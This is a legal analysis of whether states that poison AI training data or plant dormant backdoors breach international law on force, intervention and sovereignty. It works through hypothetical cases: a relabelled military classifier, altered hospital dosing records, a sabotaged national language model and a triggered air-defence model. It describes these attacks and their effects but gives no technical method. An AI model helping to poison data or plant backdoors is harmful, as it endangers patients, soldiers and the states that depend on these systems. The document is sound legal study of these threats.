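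The list deserves only moderate weight. Schmitt co-wrote the survey that reports growing support for it, though the survey quotes the governments at length. Denmark, one of the list's firmest supporters, acknowledges that few states have endorsed these particular factors. France, Sweden, the United States and the African Union each use their own selection of factors. A legal adviser can use the list to find arguments but not to make reliable predictions.

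### Does the doctor break the chain?

A claim that Case B involved a use of force depends on whether the altered records caused the wrong doses. Buchan argues that a state violates Article 2(4) only if its conduct was both the factual and the legal cause of the harm.

Conduct is a factual cause of harm that would not have happened without it. Investigators could retrain the dosing model on the original records and compare its recommendations for the 40 patients with those of the poisoned model. If the retrained model recommends safe doses, the poisoning was a factual cause. The hospital's decision to deploy the model can be another. If the retrained model makes the same mistakes, the accusation fails.

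Under this test, a saboteur can also escape responsibility if the target would have failed anyway. Suppose bad engineering alone would have made the language model in Case D useless. The insider's poisoning is then not a "but for" cause of the failure, even if it would have ruined the model on its own. Some scholars propose a different test for harm with several sufficient causes, but Buchan found little sign that international courts have adopted it.

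A factual cause may still be too remote to count in law, and states describe the necessary connection in different words:

- **Norway** lists directness as a factor. If directness covers only harm that follows in one causal step, Case B fails, because training, testing, deployment and a prescription all come between the altered record and the patient.
- **The United States** refers to harm that "proximately" results from the operation. The word is vague enough to help either side.
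- **Australia, New Zealand and the African Union** refer to effects that were expected or that a state could reasonably have expected.

Buchan prefers a standard of reasonable expectation, because a government can apply it before it acts and because it covers indirect harm. Under that standard, the doctor's use of the model does not break the chain of causation. A hospital trains a dosing model for its staff to use, and anyone who corrupts the records can expect the staff to use it. White similarly writes in Articles of War that the risks of poisoning medical or targeting data are "neither speculative nor remote".

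In Buchan's account, other people's conduct breaks the chain of causation if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. He imagines a technician who accidentally releases an AI cyber weapon from a nuclear facility's isolated network. The state that planted the weapon remains responsible for the harm it then does abroad, because such escapes are foreseeable. A doctor's trust in a tested system is more predictable than the technician's accident. The doctor's conduct might break the chain, however, if the doctor ignored a pharmacist's warning about a dose ten times the usual amount.

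The American air traffic control example supports the same conclusion. It is meant as a clear case of force, even though some of the aircraft would probably crash because controllers or pilots acted on false information. Kwik's *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* also uses foreseeable harm to decide whether an AI system's user or the opponent who interfered with it bears the attacker's duties under the law of war.

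The eight-month delay matters less than it seems to. The usual reason for considering immediacy is that sudden harm leaves a state no time to negotiate or to prevent it. A hospital that doesn't know about the poisoned data can't use the extra time to do either. Someone who hides a bomb with a long timer has still used force when it explodes, though a delay does make it harder to prove that the poisoning caused the harm.

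### What if the agents meant no harm?

Most scholars who have considered whether a use of force must be intentional think that it must, and many of them require that the state intend to use force against the particular victim. The accused state might say that its agents only wanted to embarrass the hospital's software department. The agents still had the required intention if they were virtually certain that patients would suffer, even if that was not their aim, but they may not have had it if they expected the hospital to catch the errors in testing.

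Buchan disagrees and argues that intention is unnecessary. One of his examples also involves bad data: the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by US aircraft relying on an outdated map. China condemned the act "whether deliberate or not", but the example is weak support because China did not expressly accuse the United States of breaking the ban on force. The national statements on cyber operations support his view better. None requires intention, and Australia and New Zealand explicitly include effects that were only "reasonably expected". But the governments may not have been thinking about intention when they wrote these statements, and the United States lists it as a relevant factor.

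The disagreement matters most for poison that spreads. If the hospital network shares its altered records with a clinic in a third country and patients die there, a rule that requires hostile intent towards that country would protect the poisoner. Under Buchan's approach, the outcome would depend on whether a reasonable state would have expected the sharing. It probably would have, since hospitals often pool data for research.

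### When nothing physical breaks

Case D raises a different difficulty, because nobody is hurt and every computer still works. Many governments compare cyber operations with conventional violence. The United States has said that an operation is force if it does the kind of physical damage a bomb or missile would do. The African Union's common position, adopted on behalf of 55 states, and Costa Rica's position make similar comparisons. CCDCOE's *Use of force* records that Australia refers to "traditional kinetic operations". These statements don't all exclude other kinds of harm, but they give little support to a claim that making a language model useless is a use of force.

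Other states do not limit force to operations that cause physical damage. France said in 2019 that an operation without such damage may be force, depending on its origin, the depth of the intrusion, its actual or intended effects and the nature of the target. The Netherlands said the same year that it could not rule out treating a very serious financial or economic impact as force, and Denmark took a similar view in 2023. Norway goes further, saying that digital sabotage of a state's financial and banking system, or other operations with widespread and destabilising economic effects, may break Article 2(4). Buchan, writing in 2026, still cites the French and Dutch statements for this broader view.

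Even the broader view is unlikely to cover Case D. A loss of $200 million is 0.02% of the annual output of a trillion-dollar economy, far short of the collapse of a financial system. The state lost a future capability, but the language model had never worked, and no hospital, bank or power station stopped functioning. The victim would therefore struggle to argue that it lost functionality, even though about ten states treat serious malfunction of infrastructure as a form of damage.

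CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* describes a hypothetical blackout in which intelligence agents cut power to tens of thousands of households, many of them for days, while the control room's reports suggest normal operation. The analysis finds it doubtful that this is a use of force, because the blackout causes no injury or physical damage. If that is right, the case for calling data poisoning a use of force is even weaker when the result is a failed software project.

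Buchan takes a middle position that fits the Charter fairly well. He accepts that changing data or disabling systems can be force when the effects match those of a conventional attack, but would leave purely economic harm to the rules on intervention and sovereignty. Article 2(4) was aimed at violence, and governments had long accepted that economic sanctions fell outside it. The opposing argument is that a modern state depends so heavily on computers that its enemies can paralyse it without breaking anything. That is a good reason to count a prolonged national shutdown as force, but not every expensive act of sabotage.

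Case C involved no physical harm or serious economic loss, and it would not be a use of force under any of the national positions described here, even if it greatly affected the election.

### Stuxnet, the nearest precedent

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Many observers attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has formally accepted responsibility.

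Stuxnet resembles poisoning in two ways. The attackers corrupted information people relied on, and the damage happened gradually inside a system that appeared healthy. But Stuxnet also gave the machines their destructive commands, and the false readings only stopped the operators from noticing. Poisoned records contain no such commands, and in Case B they harm a patient only because the model learned from them and the staff followed its advice. An accused state would stress this difference.

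Stuxnet physically destroyed equipment, so whether it was a use of force should have been an easy legal question. Corn and Jensen wrote in Articles of War in 2024 that many commentators had called it one but no state had. Iran declared in 2020 that cyber operations causing widespread and grave material damage can be force, but the declaration made no formal claim about Stuxnet's attack on Natanz.

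This silence shows how little state practice there is, but not that states considered Stuxnet lawful. A victim may not want to reveal how badly it was hurt, or to face pressure to retaliate, and its enemies have no reason to make the accusation for it. If governments would not publicly call the wrecking of centrifuges a use of force, they will probably be even more reluctant to use the term for poisoned training data.

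### Are Corn and Jensen right?

Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to amount to a use of force, and they are right about the operations against China's AI programme that they discuss in Articles of War. Case D is similar to those operations and falls below the threshold even on most broad views of what counts as force. So does Case A, as long as the contractor finds the altered labels before any soldier relies on the classifier.

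Corn and Jensen's conclusion does not fit Case B once patients die. The harm is physical, a reasonable state would have expected it, and an independent test can link it to the altered records. They accept that cyber sabotage can sometimes be force, so the case is an exception to their generalisation and does not refute it. The exception is broad, because it covers poisoned data for any system that people trust with their safety.

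Case A is harder if troops die. Suppose soldiers use the poisoned classifier at a checkpoint abroad, and a militia approaches in a vehicle of the relabelled type. The classifier marks the vehicle as friendly, the soldiers hold their fire, and the militia kills six of them. The poisoner could foresee something like this, since the obvious reason to label a hostile vehicle as friendly is to let it come close. Even Conti, who recommends poisoning, concedes in Articles of War that misidentification could lead to physical destruction.

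However, the militia's decision to attack is more independent than the doctor's prescription, and the poisoning state would say that the militia alone killed the guards. The victim could cite *Nicaragua*, in which the judges treated arming and training the contras as a use of force in itself. As Schmitt and Pakkam point out, the judges didn't need to hold the United States responsible for what the contras did later. But the comparison is loose, because the United States chose the fighters it armed, whereas the poisoner helps anyone who drives that type of vehicle. The victim therefore has an arguable claim, though a weaker one than the hospital's.

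Whether the poisoning is itself a use of force matters much less if the poisoner's own soldiers drive the vehicle, because their gunfire is plainly force. An army that poisons a rival's data to prepare for war may therefore never have to defend the poisoning as a separate use of force.

### A backdoor that has not fired

A backdoor may stay inactive in a model for years. Suppose a state has poisoned a model used in another state's air defences so that the model ignores any aircraft with a certain radar signature, and no such aircraft has yet appeared. Has the first state already used force?

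Buchan would not treat poisoning training data as a use of force. He argues that Article 2(4) concerns effects. On his reading of state practice, a state does not use force merely by placing software capable of attack in another state's systems, however large the intrusion. He compares such intrusions to military flights into foreign airspace, which states have not treated as breaches of the ban on force.

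The mines in *Nicaragua* are a closer comparison. A backdoor whose trigger occurs in ordinary use resembles a mine more than a gun, because the victim can set it off without any further act by the poisoner. The court treated laying the mines as a use of force, but some had exploded by the time it ruled, so the judgment does not settle whether laying a mine that has not exploded is also a use of force.

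France's criteria could lead to a different answer, since they include an operation's intended effects. A French lawyer could point out that a foreign state had penetrated a military system in order to make it fail in war. This is probably the best argument for calling a dormant backdoor force. But it rests on one government's list of criteria, and that list was not written with backdoors in mind. On the present evidence, planting one is not yet a use of force. (The later section on responsibility deals with the date of the breach if it eventually does harm.)

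Article 2(4) also forbids threats of force. Buchan thinks that placing attack software in a foreign network may be an unlawful threat, but he also writes that a threat requires a state to manifest its intention to use force. A state that plants a secret backdoor shows the victim no such intention. But if the poisoner lets the victim know that its air defences will fail unless it gives up a disputed island, the poisoner has made a threat, and the threat is unlawful because the attack would be unlawful.

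A dormant backdoor is thus usually neither a use nor a threat of force while it remains secret. The poisoner may have gained a decisive military advantage without yet breaking Article 2(4), although it may have broken other rules.

### When could the victim use force in self-defence?

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Most governments that have addressed the point in their cyber positions follow *Nicaragua* in reserving "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. According to CCDCOE's *Self defence*, only cyber operations that seriously injure or kill a number of people, or cause significant damage or destruction, are undoubtedly armed attacks.

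Three deaths in one hospital network may or may not be enough. The case would be much stronger if the same agents had poisoned dosing data across the country and killed hundreds. The victim could also count the effects of smaller operations together. France, Singapore and NATO accept that related cyber attacks can together amount to an armed attack, and the *Tallinn Manual* requires only that they come from the same source or from several sources acting together. A state that poisoned twenty hospital networks separately could not insist that each operation be judged alone.

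Non-physical harm is even less likely to qualify as an armed attack than as a use of force under Article 2(4). Schmitt and Pakkam found only one state, France, that clearly accepts economic damage alone as a possible armed attack. Finland says the question needs further thought, and the Netherlands has noted that states have reached no consensus. On any ordinary reading, therefore, Case D is not an armed attack.

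The United States, by contrast, holds that any unlawful use of force gives the victim a right of self-defence, so it would not need to show that Case B was especially grave. Schmitt and Pakkam know of no other state that has publicly adopted this position for cyber operations. If the poisoning killed three patients in American hospitals, the US government could claim a right of self-defence. Most other governments would reject that claim and say that the United States had suffered a use of force but must respond by peaceful means.

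Even under the American view, force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. O'Meara (2025) explains in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* that force must be a last resort and that repairing a weakness may make force unnecessary. In Case B, the hospital can switch the model off and go back to calculating doses by hand. After that, the poison can hurt nobody else, and a military strike would look like punishment. CCDCOE's analysis of the blackout reaches the same conclusion, because the victim identified the source only after it had restored the power.

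This is a serious limit in practice, because by the time a state has discovered the poison, linked it to the deaths and identified the culprit, it has usually been able to stop using the model. It would still have a case for force if it could show that the attack was continuing, for instance because the same agents were corrupting other hospitals' systems faster than engineers could find the damage.

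### What makes a dormant backdoor imminent?

Many states accept that a state may defend itself before an armed attack begins if the attack is imminent. The traditional standard comes from an 1842 letter by US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who required a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A backdoor that might be triggered at any time, or never, does not meet this standard.

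Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts preferred a looser standard, which Australia also supports. Under this standard, a state may act when the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. France accepts self-defence against an attack that is about to happen but rejects force against a merely possible one. The African Union calls anticipatory self-defence controversial and favours a restrictive reading of Article 51.

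Planting a backdoor in an air defence model, like buying a bomber, shows that a state wants the ability to attack but doesn't show that it has decided to attack. The victim also usually hasn't reached its last chance to defend itself, because once it knows about the backdoor, it can disconnect the model or put people back in charge. Until it knows, it can't invoke self-defence.

The exception would be a state that knows its air defence model is compromised but cannot replace it for several months. If it also learns that the poisoner's bombers are preparing to take off, and it can't stop them by other means, it might lawfully strike first under the looser standard. The air raid would then be the imminent armed attack, and the backdoor would matter because it left the victim unable to wait and shoot the bombers down.

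## Is it coercive enough to be a prohibited intervention?

A poisoning operation that is not a use of force may still be a prohibited intervention. In paragraph 205 of the *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice set two requirements for such an intervention. The act must concern matters that the victim state is entitled to decide freely, and it must use "methods of coercion" to affect the state's choices on those matters. The court called coercion "the very essence" of prohibited intervention but never defined it. In 2019 the Dutch government still thought that the definition was not fully settled.

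Marko Milanovic, a law professor at the University of Reading, gives the clearest account of the problem in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law* (2023). He starts with the easy cases. A state coerces another if it uses or threatens unlawful force, or if it gives money or intelligence to rebels there. Trying to persuade another state is not coercion. Poisoning and economic sanctions fall somewhere in between. The judges in *Nicaragua* did not explain why the American embargo was not a prohibited intervention, so lawyers have no reasoning to extend to sabotage.

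### Which AI systems fall within the reserved domain?

The first element is usually easy to satisfy. A matter belongs to the reserved domain if international law leaves the state any real discretion over it, even if treaties regulate parts of it. Milanovic's examples include the Trump administration's pressure on other governments to keep equipment from the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks. Those governments were free to choose their own suppliers, so the pressure concerned a matter in their reserved domain, whether or not it was coercive. A government is also free to decide whether its army will use an AI classifier and who will build it. Case A therefore meets the first element even though the server belongs to a contractor.

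Public health also qualifies. Corn's 2020 essay *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention* places the adoption and implementation of health policy within a state's own jurisdiction. That covers the public hospital network in Case B.

The national language model in Case D is a newer kind of asset, but it probably falls within the reserved domain too. Milanovic considers the development of a microchip industry arguably part of that domain, and governments increasingly treat AI in the same way. Kurosaki's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) cites an index of nearly 130 national initiatives, in more than 50 countries, to build AI capabilities free of foreign control. According to Corn, however, a government's purely commercial activities generally fall outside the reserved domain. A state that funds a model to serve its schools and ministries therefore has a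 better claim than one that funds a model only to sell subscriptions.

The rule protects states, so it normally doesn't cover a private company's chatbot. Poisoning a commercial model to help a rival company may be a crime, but it is an intervention only if the poisoner is using the company to coerce its government. Corn and Jensen write in Articles of War that whether the data is private or public may matter in deciding if the reserved domain is affected, but has little bearing on coercion.

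A state's reserved domain covers only matters on which international law leaves it a choice. In Milanovic's example, a cyber operation that stops an army from inciting genocide on social media is not an intervention, because no state may choose to incite genocide. The same reasoning would apply to poisoning a model that another state was training to design biological weapons, if a treaty bound that state not to develop them. The operation might still break other rules. The argument does not extend to ordinary military AI. The laws of war regulate how armies use such systems, but governments keep wide discretion over whether to have them. Corn warns that international regulation of a subject does not entitle other states to use coercion.

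### Extortion needs a demand

Milanovic argues that lawyers use the word "coercion" for two different things. In extortion, one state makes a demand and threatens harm if the other refuses. Saudi Arabia and its allies did this to Qatar in 2017, when they presented thirteen demands, including the closure of the Al Jazeera television station, and cut off flights and trade. In coercion as control, one state directly takes away another's ability to carry out its own choice, without making a demand. An example is secretly changing the result of a vote count.

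Nobody makes a demand in Cases A, B or D. If extortion were the only kind of coercion, none of the three would be an intervention, and a state could poison any training data without breaking this rule as long as it made no demand.

The analysis changes if the poisoner makes a demand. Suppose the poisoner in Case D threatens to ruin the replacement model too unless the government cancels a defence agreement. The demand concerns foreign policy, and the government must now weigh its alliance against losing another year's work. In extortion, only the demand has to concern the reserved domain, and the harm can fall anywhere. Making the same demand while corrupting a private company's chatbot would therefore also be an intervention if the threatened harm were serious enough.

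How serious must it be? Milanovic discusses three possible thresholds:

- **Force and agreed cases only.** The threat to the language model would not count.
- **Violation of the victim's rights.** The threat would count if the sabotage broke another rule, such as respect for sovereignty.
- **Severity.** The threat would count if the harm were severe for that particular victim, even if the act were otherwise lawful.

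Milanovic favours including severe harms and would take the victim's size into account, since a threat that would cripple San Marino might barely affect the United States. A $200 million loss would be 10% of annual output in a $2 billion economy. The standard is vague, but it reflects how extortion works, because a larger loss puts more pressure on the victim.

The threat can be unlawful even if the victim resists it or the coercing state is bluffing, as long as the victim reasonably believes it. A bluff about poisoning would be hard to expose because backdoored models pass routine tests, so a government that received a credible warning could not easily prove that its models had no backdoors. A state might therefore commit an unlawful intervention by threatening to use backdoors that it had never planted.

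### Losing control without a threat

Milanovic supports the control model with examples that states already accept. The Friendly Relations Declaration, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in 1970, forbids states to finance armed groups seeking to overthrow another government, whether or not the sponsor demands anything. Lawyers also widely regard premature recognition of a breakaway region as a state as intervention. Governments that have published positions on cyber operations agree that at least some election tampering is intervention, and such tampering usually involves no demand.

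Some scholars, including Ori Pomson, would treat such examples as a closed list. On that view, lawyers can't use the fact that funding rebels counts as coercion to decide whether poisoning data does. They must wait until states agree on the new case. Milanovic replies that states accepted coercion as a general concept, just as they accepted force. His argument is stronger, since a closed list could hardly apply to any new technology. But it doesn't establish how much control a state must lose for an act to be coercive.

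The UK has gone furthest in explaining what it would treat as coercion. In her May 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*, Suella Braverman, then Attorney General, gave two obvious examples, delaying another state's election and preventing it from distributing tax revenue to fund essential services. She argued that an operation may also be coercive if it deprives a state of its "freedom of control" over matters it is entitled to decide freely, even if nobody can identify a specific act the state was forced to perform or abandon.

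Braverman's examples covered energy, medical care, the economy and elections. They included disabling hospital computer systems, disrupting supplies of essential medicines, cutting power to homes and schools, and disrupting the networks through which a state conducts monetary policy. She said lawyers must consider an operation's overall scale and effect, and conceded that the exact limits of coercion were not yet settled. The UK has a particular reason to read the non-intervention rule broadly, because it does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule for cyber operations. Its position is therefore self-interested, though Milanovic points out that other states' positions are too.

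Other governments have chosen different wording. The table uses the statements that Milanovic quotes and applies them to poisoning without a demand.

| State | What makes an operation coercive | Likely result for secret poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Compelling a state to do something it would not do voluntarily, in order to change its behaviour | May cover poison that steers a government's decisions, but doubtful for poison that only breaks a system |
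| Germany | Significantly influencing or thwarting a state's internal processes, on a scale comparable to coercion by other means | Could cover the ruin of a major public programme |
| Australia | Effectively depriving a state of the ability to control or govern inherently sovereign matters | Could cover poison that disables a public function, less clearly one failed project |
| New Zealand | Intending to deprive a state of control over inherently sovereign functions | Could cover health systems, if the operation deliberately causes a significant loss of functionality |
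| Poland | Harming the working of a state's political, economic, military or social system in a way that may change its conduct | Broad enough for military AI as well as hospitals |

None of the quoted passages mentions training data, and most states have published no view on coercion in cyberspace. The United States has also expressed doubts about the broader approach. In April 2023 Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, warned that if loss of control were enough by itself, almost any disruptive cyber activity might become an intervention, even if the responsible state had affected the victim unwittingly. Milanovic answers this concern by requiring both intent and a serious effect.

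### The classifier, the hospitals and the ruined model

Case D is the strongest of the three under the control model. The state decided to have its own language model, and the insider's sabotage kept it from having one for a year. The government can still rebuild the model, but a temporary loss may be enough, since Braverman counts delaying an election as coercion.

The United States has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced microchips to China, expressly to hamper China's ability to develop and produce its own. Milanovic leaves open whether this is an intervention. If it is not, severity alone can hardly explain why causing a $200 million loss would be. The better distinction is between withholding one's own goods and spoiling something the other state already has. A lawyer for the victim in Case D should therefore rely on how the poisoner caused the loss as well as on its size.

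In Case A the victim wants an army that can recognise hostile vehicles. The altered labels remove part of that ability, but that part may be too small for the act to count as coercive. Milanovic contrasts hacking a single voting machine with changing results across important districts. Misreading one vehicle type in one of many classifiers seems closer to the single voting machine. The claim of coercion becomes much stronger if the classifier controls the defences along a whole border and the vehicle is the one the poisoner's army would use to cross it.

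It matters less that nobody has yet used the classifier. Milanovic would include failed attempts at control, because a state that pays foreign officers to stage a coup has intervened even if the coup fails. The *Tallinn Manual* does not require success either. Krass, discussing coercion generally, made the practical argument that if only successful operations counted, a state with good defences would lose its right to complain because it had protected itself.

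The ban on intervention may therefore apply earlier than the ban on force. The backdoor that makes an air defence model ignore certain aircraft is probably not a use of force while it stays inactive, but it could already be an intervention. Once the victim state relies on the model, it believes it has a defence that it does not have. A sceptic would answer that the poisoner has only prepared to take control and may never do so. No court has decided the point, but the victim's argument is stronger here than under Article 2(4).

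Case B is a less clear example of coercion than the harm to patients suggests. If patients die and the operation is a use of force, Milanovic would also regard it as coercive in principle, at least if the poisoner had the necessary intent. If all 40 recover, the victim state has to show a serious loss of control over its health service. Milanovic thinks states will more readily agree that an operation is coercive if it cripples vaccine distribution in a pandemic than if it is a low-level intrusion into a health system, even one that requires repairs. The hospitals in Case B never stopped working, so the case doesn't closely match Braverman's examples either. It would match them if the network had to suspend treatment for thousands of people while doctors checked every dose. The rule on intervention protects a government's control over public health, not each patient, so serious harm to a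 few people does not automatically make an operation a prohibited intervention.

### Can a state be coerced without knowing it?

None of the three victims knew about the poisoning when it happened. A state can't give in to a demand it hasn't received, so extortion is impossible without the victim's knowledge. Milanovic argues that coercion through control doesn't require that knowledge. An operation to falsify a vote count works best if nobody notices it, because a government that found out would hold the vote again. If ignorance prevented coercion, the most successful operations would be lawful, at least until the victim discovered them. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that the victim doesn't have to know.

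This convincingly shows that a state can lose control of something without noticing, but not that corrupting training data takes away that control. Kurosaki, a law professor at Tohoku University in Japan, wrote in July 2026 that a state keeps its "freedom of choice over policy" when someone secretly corrupts its training data, so such operations fall outside the UK's approach to intervention. He doesn't argue this at length, but he similarly says that stealing a model's parameters deprives a state of an asset without compelling any change in its decisions. On this view, the government in Case D is still free to want a national model and to pay for another one.

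Corn draws on criminal law to argue that deception can take away a free choice as effectively as a threat. Since at least 1779, English common law has treated a person who obtains goods by a trick as a thief, because the trick invalidates the owner's consent. Lying to the person at the door to get into a house can count as the "breaking" in burglary. US law on human trafficking lists fraud alongside force and coercion. Corn infers that covert deception aimed at a state's sovereign decisions can be coercive without any threat. Open propaganda is different, because the target government can see it and answer it.

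The international lawyer Nicholas Tsagourias reaches a similar conclusion. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, he regards an operation as unlawful intervention if it aims to take control of a sovereign matter "through subterfuge", by exposing information, corrupting it or making it unavailable. Changing the labels in a training set corrupts information. But Tsagourias was writing about disinformation and leaked documents, and his test also requires control over a sovereign matter, which a minor corruption of data might not achieve.

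Which view is right depends largely on what the model does. Suppose a foreign ministry uses a language model to summarise thousands of reports on whether a neighbour is obeying an arms treaty. Foreign agents poison the model so that it leaves out evidence of cheating, and the minister decides to stay in the treaty. The poisoning state got the decision it wanted by controlling what she knew, without threatening her. This case fits Corn's comparison with theft by trickery well, but not Kurosaki's claim.

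In Case D the deception only hides the sabotage. The government was not misled when it chose to fund a language model, but it lost the model anyway. Corn's theory therefore adds little, and the victim has to rely on loss of control. Case A mixes the two. The label "friendly" deceives a soldier into holding fire, but that is a battlefield decision, not a choice of defence policy.

Corn admits that his argument also has limits. Most of his examples come from American law, and lawyers disagree about how to identify general principles of law and how much weight to give them. States also deceive one another constantly, so a rule against every lie would be unrealistic. Smulders (2026), in *International law and the challenge of disinformation*, finds that the prevailing approach to operations aimed at people's beliefs remains conservative. Austria is an exception. In its 2024 position, it gave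 an example of a prohibited intervention that includes no threat or demand: a large disinformation campaign about government corruption that eventually forces the government to resign.

Kurosaki is also too quick to exclude poisoning from the UK's approach. Braverman spoke of freedom of control as well as freedom of choice, and expressly included covert operations. If poisoned data made a hospital's systems fail and stopped essential treatment, the operation would fit her description even if health policy had not changed. Kurosaki has a stronger case for excluding a backdoor that has not yet had any effect, because Braverman's examples all involve actual disruption.

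### Must the poisoner intend to coerce?

In Articles of War, Corn and Jensen apply the rule to data poisoning. In their view, the decisive issue is the outcome the poisoner intends. If the United States corrupted Chinese data to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, the operation might be coercive. They would also consider where the data came from and how valuable it was at that stage of AI development.

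This test is sensible, but it supports their conclusion less than they suggest. They discuss poisoning as a way to impede China's progress in AI. A state may freely choose to develop AI, and the operation would be meant to make that choice fail. Their view that carefully designed operations need not break the rule is therefore easiest to defend for operations against minor or private projects, and much harder to defend for operations against a government's main national model.

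Germany, New Zealand and Finland say that the intervening state must have a coercive purpose, and most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed. Many other governments haven't taken a position. Milanovic considers the question open for the control model but favours requiring intent, because otherwise the rule would cover far too much. For example, if one country's pollution forces its neighbour to take protective measures, he would not call that coercion unless the polluter meant to interfere.

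The intent requirement matters when poisoned data spreads beyond its target. Suppose the altered images from Case A end up in a shared dataset, and a third country's border agency trains a classifier on them. The poisoner never meant to affect that country. If intervention requires intent, the third country has not suffered one, although it may have a claim under another rule. If intent is not required, the third country might have the same claim as the intended victim.

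The relevant intent is to deprive the state of control, and the poisoner's deeper motive doesn't matter. In *Nicaragua* the judges found an intervention without having to decide whether the United States shared the contras' aim of overthrowing the government. But intending harm is not always enough. An agent who alters dosing records only to kill one exiled dissident does not intend to deprive the state of control over its hospital system.

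Investigators will rarely find a written order, so they have to infer intent from the operation itself. New Zealand accepts that intent can be inferred from effects, and Corn would look at the nature of the deception and its targets. Effects are of little help when a backdoor is dormant, but its design may be strong evidence of intent. A trigger that occurs naturally only on one ministry's computers points to that ministry as the target. In Case A, vandals would be unlikely to relabel 2,000 images so that one type of vehicle appeared friendly.

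Case D is harder to judge from the data alone, because careless or dishonest contractors also produce bad examples. Payments from a foreign intelligence service, or instructions to keep damaging each new version, would be better evidence. In Case B, the defence might say that the agents altered the records accidentally while covering up a theft of medical files. Investigators could test this by checking whether the agents changed only the fields that the dosing model used.

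## Does it violate the target state's sovereignty?

Poisoning often doesn't kill anyone or force a government to change its policies. A victim state that can't prove force or coercion can still argue that the poisoner violated its sovereignty, and in many cases this is its best claim. The claim also matters because a state may take countermeasures only in response to a breach of international law.

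Outside cyberspace, a state can violate another's sovereignty without damaging anything, as American reconnaissance flights over Nicaragua did. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (Terry, 2024) describes the Chinese surveillance balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. State Department officials called its presence "a clear violation of our sovereignty, as well as international law", although they alleged no damage. Police who investigate a crime abroad without the local government's consent also violate that state's sovereignty. Governments disagree about whether entering a foreign computer without causing damage does too.

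### Where governments stand

The African Union takes the strictest position. In January 2024 it declared, on behalf of its 55 member states, that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful, however little harm it does. The online collection Cyber Law Toolkit includes the text as *Common position of the African Union (2024)*. The African Union argues that states' technical capabilities are so unequal that a threshold of harm would mainly benefit the most powerful, who could enter everyone else's systems as long as they did no damage. Kurosaki adds that the African Union's members have overwhelmingly been targets of such operations, so they lose little by adopting a strict rule.

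France said in 2019 that any cyberattack on French digital systems breaches its sovereignty, as do "any effects produced on French territory by digital means" (Cyber Law Toolkit, *National position of France (2019)*). Iran holds a similar view (Cyber Law Toolkit, *Scenario 01*). Supporters call this approach "pure sovereignty", as in the title of Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024). It has the practical advantage of matching how computer emergency teams and criminal law already treat hacking (Opinio Juris, *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace*, 2019). But only the African Union takes this position without qualification. Iran says that an intrusion "may" be a violation, as does another French text from 2019 quoted by Cyber Law Toolkit.

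Most Western states that have published a view follow the effects-based approach in the commentary to Rule 4 of the *Tallinn Manual*. Under this approach, a remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or injury, makes computer infrastructure lose functionality, or interferes with or usurps "inherently governmental functions". The Manual's experts could not define that phrase, but they agreed that it includes running elections.

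Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of the Czech Republic (2024)* says that a cyber operation must cause significant harmful effects to violate sovereignty. The Czech government wants this threshold because cyberspace is open and global, and officials constantly do things that involve computers abroad. A detective who reads a public website hosted in another country is, in a sense, using state power there, but nobody thinks that the detective has broken international law. This example doesn't fully support the threshold, because the detective, unlike a hacker, has permission for the access. States also have a less public reason for wanting a threshold, which is that it leaves them freer to run their own cyber operations. Kurosaki, who has advised the Japanese government, writes that Japan's programme of active cyber defence relies on that freedom.

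The United Kingdom denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that cyber operations can violate. Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, said in 2018 that he could not derive from the general principle of sovereignty any ban on cyber activity short of intervention. The government repeated the point in 2021, arguing that a prohibition must be clearly established in custom or in a treaty. This argument is legally respectable, but it also protects British intelligence. Kurosaki observes that under a strict rule, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ would be acting unlawfully when it entered foreign networks, even if it damaged nothing. Few states share the UK's position. Terry recounts that Britain had to add a reservation when NATO's 2020 doctrine on cyber operations affirmed that sovereignty is a rule.

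The United States has avoided taking a firm position. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser said that remote operations on computers abroad are not unlawful in themselves, and that this is clearest where they have minimal effects or none. In 2020 the Defense Department's general counsel said that there did not appear to be a rule making every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace unlawful. In its 2021 national position, the United States accepted only that an operation may break international law "in certain circumstances". Kurosaki argues that the United States avoids a firm rule because it would constrain the National Security Agency and Cyber Command while American capabilities are dominant.

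According to the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026), delivered at the UN in July, more than 100 states have now published positions on how international law applies to cyber operations, individually or through a regional body. Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu examined the NATO allies' positions for CCDCOE in *International Legal Perspectives on Cyber Operations* (2026). According to ComplexDiscovery's summary of the results, *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, 17 of the 32 allies have issued their own positions, ten more rely on a declaration that the EU adopted in November 2024, and five have published nothing. Most allies would probably treat an operation with substantial harmful effects as a breach of sovereignty, treat one with negligible effects as no breach, and judge anything in between case by case.

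Much data poisoning falls in between. The table shows how the four cases look to a state that accepts sovereignty as a rule.

| Case | Pure sovereignty | Effects-based approach |
|---|---|---|
| A, the classifier | Breach as soon as the agents break in | Doubtful until the classifier fails in use |
| B, the hospitals | Breach as soon as the agents enter the hospitals' system | Breach if patients are injured, otherwise arguable |
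| C, the articles | Probably no breach, because nobody enters a system | Probably no breach |
| D, the language model | Probably a breach, although the insider had permission to use the system | Probably a breach |

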